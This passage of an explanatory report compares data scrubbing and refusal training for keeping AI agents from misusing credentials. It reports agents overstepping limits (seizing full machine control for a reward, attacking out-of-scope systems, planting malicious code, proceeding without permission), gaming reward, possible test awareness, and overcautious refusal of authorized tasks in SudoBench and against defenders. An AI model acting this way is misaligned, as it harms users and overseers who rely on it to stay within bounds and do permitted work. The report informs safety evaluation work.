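Developers usually teach refusals after pretraining. Since July, OpenAI has said it is adding more safety material to pretraining, including material on the risks of unauthorized access, to give models "stronger foundations" for safe behaviour. It is also adding checks during reinforcement learning, a later stage, to discourage unsafe actions.

OpenAI's investigation suggests why the later checks are needed. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to ignore limits it learned earlier, whether in pretraining or afterwards.

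OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the new pretraining material. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in several tests, but OpenAI had changed both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning, so the tests don't show how much each change contributed.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their safety tests. The results in the 2026 cards are relevant to credentials, but most of the figures cover all kinds of unauthorized actions.

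TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Anthropic warned in the model's system card that it could be "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, and take risky actions without asking permission. The article also describes a test by the security company Aikido, in which the model found a flaw in a made-up gym's booking software and exploited it in nine of ten runs. Aikido's researchers thought the model would have refused more often with extended reasoning, which they had not switched on.

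After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible security task would attack something outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the intrusion, did so in 48.2% of cases when it ran without production safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test of unsafe behaviour while using a computer, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra.

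The 0% result does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, as OpenAI warned when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. OpenAI also explained how the new test related to Astra's training and noted that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside evaluations from the same system card. In these simulations, Astra tried to plant malicious code in open-source projects, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Socket sells software security products, but OpenAI itself published these findings.

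### How often agents overstep or refuse too much

Agents need credentials for ordinary work, such as managing accounts and responding to administrative notices, so a model that refused to use them would be safe but of little use. *CredLeakBench* (2026) therefore pairs phishing sites, which try to trick an agent into revealing a password, with legitimate sites that need one. It counts the credentials an agent gives to the wrong site and the legitimate tasks it refuses.

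*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) used a similar design for requests at a fictional consulting firm. Each of its 135 pairs contained the same request with and without authorization. An agent passed a pair only if it carried out the authorized request and declined the other. The researchers first tested ten models without telling them who had permission to do what, as is normal in the four agent systems the paper examined. The models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and passed only 5.8%.

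When the researchers told the models what the user was allowed to do and who had written each document, the pass rate rose to 49%, but the models still failed more than a third of the authorized requests on average. The most common stated reason was that the material was sensitive, such as personnel records. A few of the failures were runs that hit a length limit or ended in an error, rather than refusals.

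Siu and colleagues also calculated that the pass rate would reach only 63% if a separate program perfectly blocked every unauthorized action, because such a program cannot make a model do something it has failed to do. They conclude that permission checks belong in the software around the model, and that excessive refusal is a problem for model developers to solve.

A model can also have a low rate of overstepping its authorization because it does very little. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with no attacker involved, on tasks that offered a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs, usually by looking at more data than it needed. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of the tasks.

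The researchers designed the tasks to provoke overstepping, so these rates do not show how often it happens in normal use. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without it. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues tested Astra, so the newest models may handle the trade-off better. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its recent predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones.

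### When refusals blocked the defenders

Refusals can especially hamper defenders after a break-in. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days.

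Hugging Face does not say whether the models themselves refused or separate filters stopped the requests, so the case shows a drawback of safeguards in general. It also says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises preparing for incidents by choosing and testing a model that can run in-house. Using such a model also meant that the credentials mentioned in the log never left Hugging Face's own systems.

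Scrubbing would not have caused this problem, because a model trained without real credentials can still read a log that contains them and explain what an attacker did with each one.

### Trusted access

Developers have responded with trusted-access schemes, in which security workers apply to use a model with fewer restrictions. The developer can keep stricter refusals for everyone else. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion and invited other defenders to apply.

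OpenAI has since made the levels of access more distinct. By default, Astra helps to review code for security problems and fix them, but refuses to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI said it would allow more of this work, including the analysis of malicious software, through a programme called Daybreak. It has also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of request from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic went further with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release generally and gave to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

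These schemes help most if a company joins before it needs them, because a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not have time to apply. Approved users may still have to send stolen credentials and attack data to an outside provider, which Hugging Face avoided by using its own machines. An approved user's login also becomes a valuable target, since an intruder who stole it could gain the same access.

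Trusted access also does little to stop agents that exceed their instructions. It helps a developer decide which people to trust, but the people running the agents in July were OpenAI's own researchers, and none of them had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

Even approved users may encounter other safeguards. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour, and says these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if a program started the task through the API, the task stops.

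### How the two approaches compare

The difference in durability is clearest in open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can train it further on examples of compliance, which may remove its refusals. The effect of scrubbing should survive further training because a model cannot relearn a random key unless someone supplies it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the effect of filtering largely survived further training.

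Outsiders can test refusal training more easily than scrubbing, because they need only the finished model. Checking how well a developer scrubbed its data requires the training corpus, which the leading companies keep private. But a model that refuses in every test may still comply in a situation that nobody tested. The model's written reasoning can help show whether it noticed that a credential was off limits, although OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

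| | Scrubbing | Training a model not to output memorized credentials | Training an agent not to use credentials without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on recall | Prevents it for every credential removed, but not for those the detector missed | Hides the credential but leaves it in the weights | Leaves the credential in the weights, but may stop the agent from using it |
| Effect on run-time search | None, unless the public source is scrubbed too | Little or none | Can stop the agent from using what it finds, if it recognizes that it lacks permission |
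| Durability in open-weight models | High | Low, because users can train refusals away | Low, for the same reason, and users can also omit protective instructions |
| Cost to legitimate users | Small: the model may lack some harmless strings | Small, unless it also blocks sample keys or security work | Potentially large: agents may refuse authorized tasks, and defenders may need special access |
| How to check it | Search the corpus again and inspect a sample by hand | Try to extract known training data, though failure does not prove that it is gone | Test matched authorized and unauthorized tasks, and examine logs of real use |
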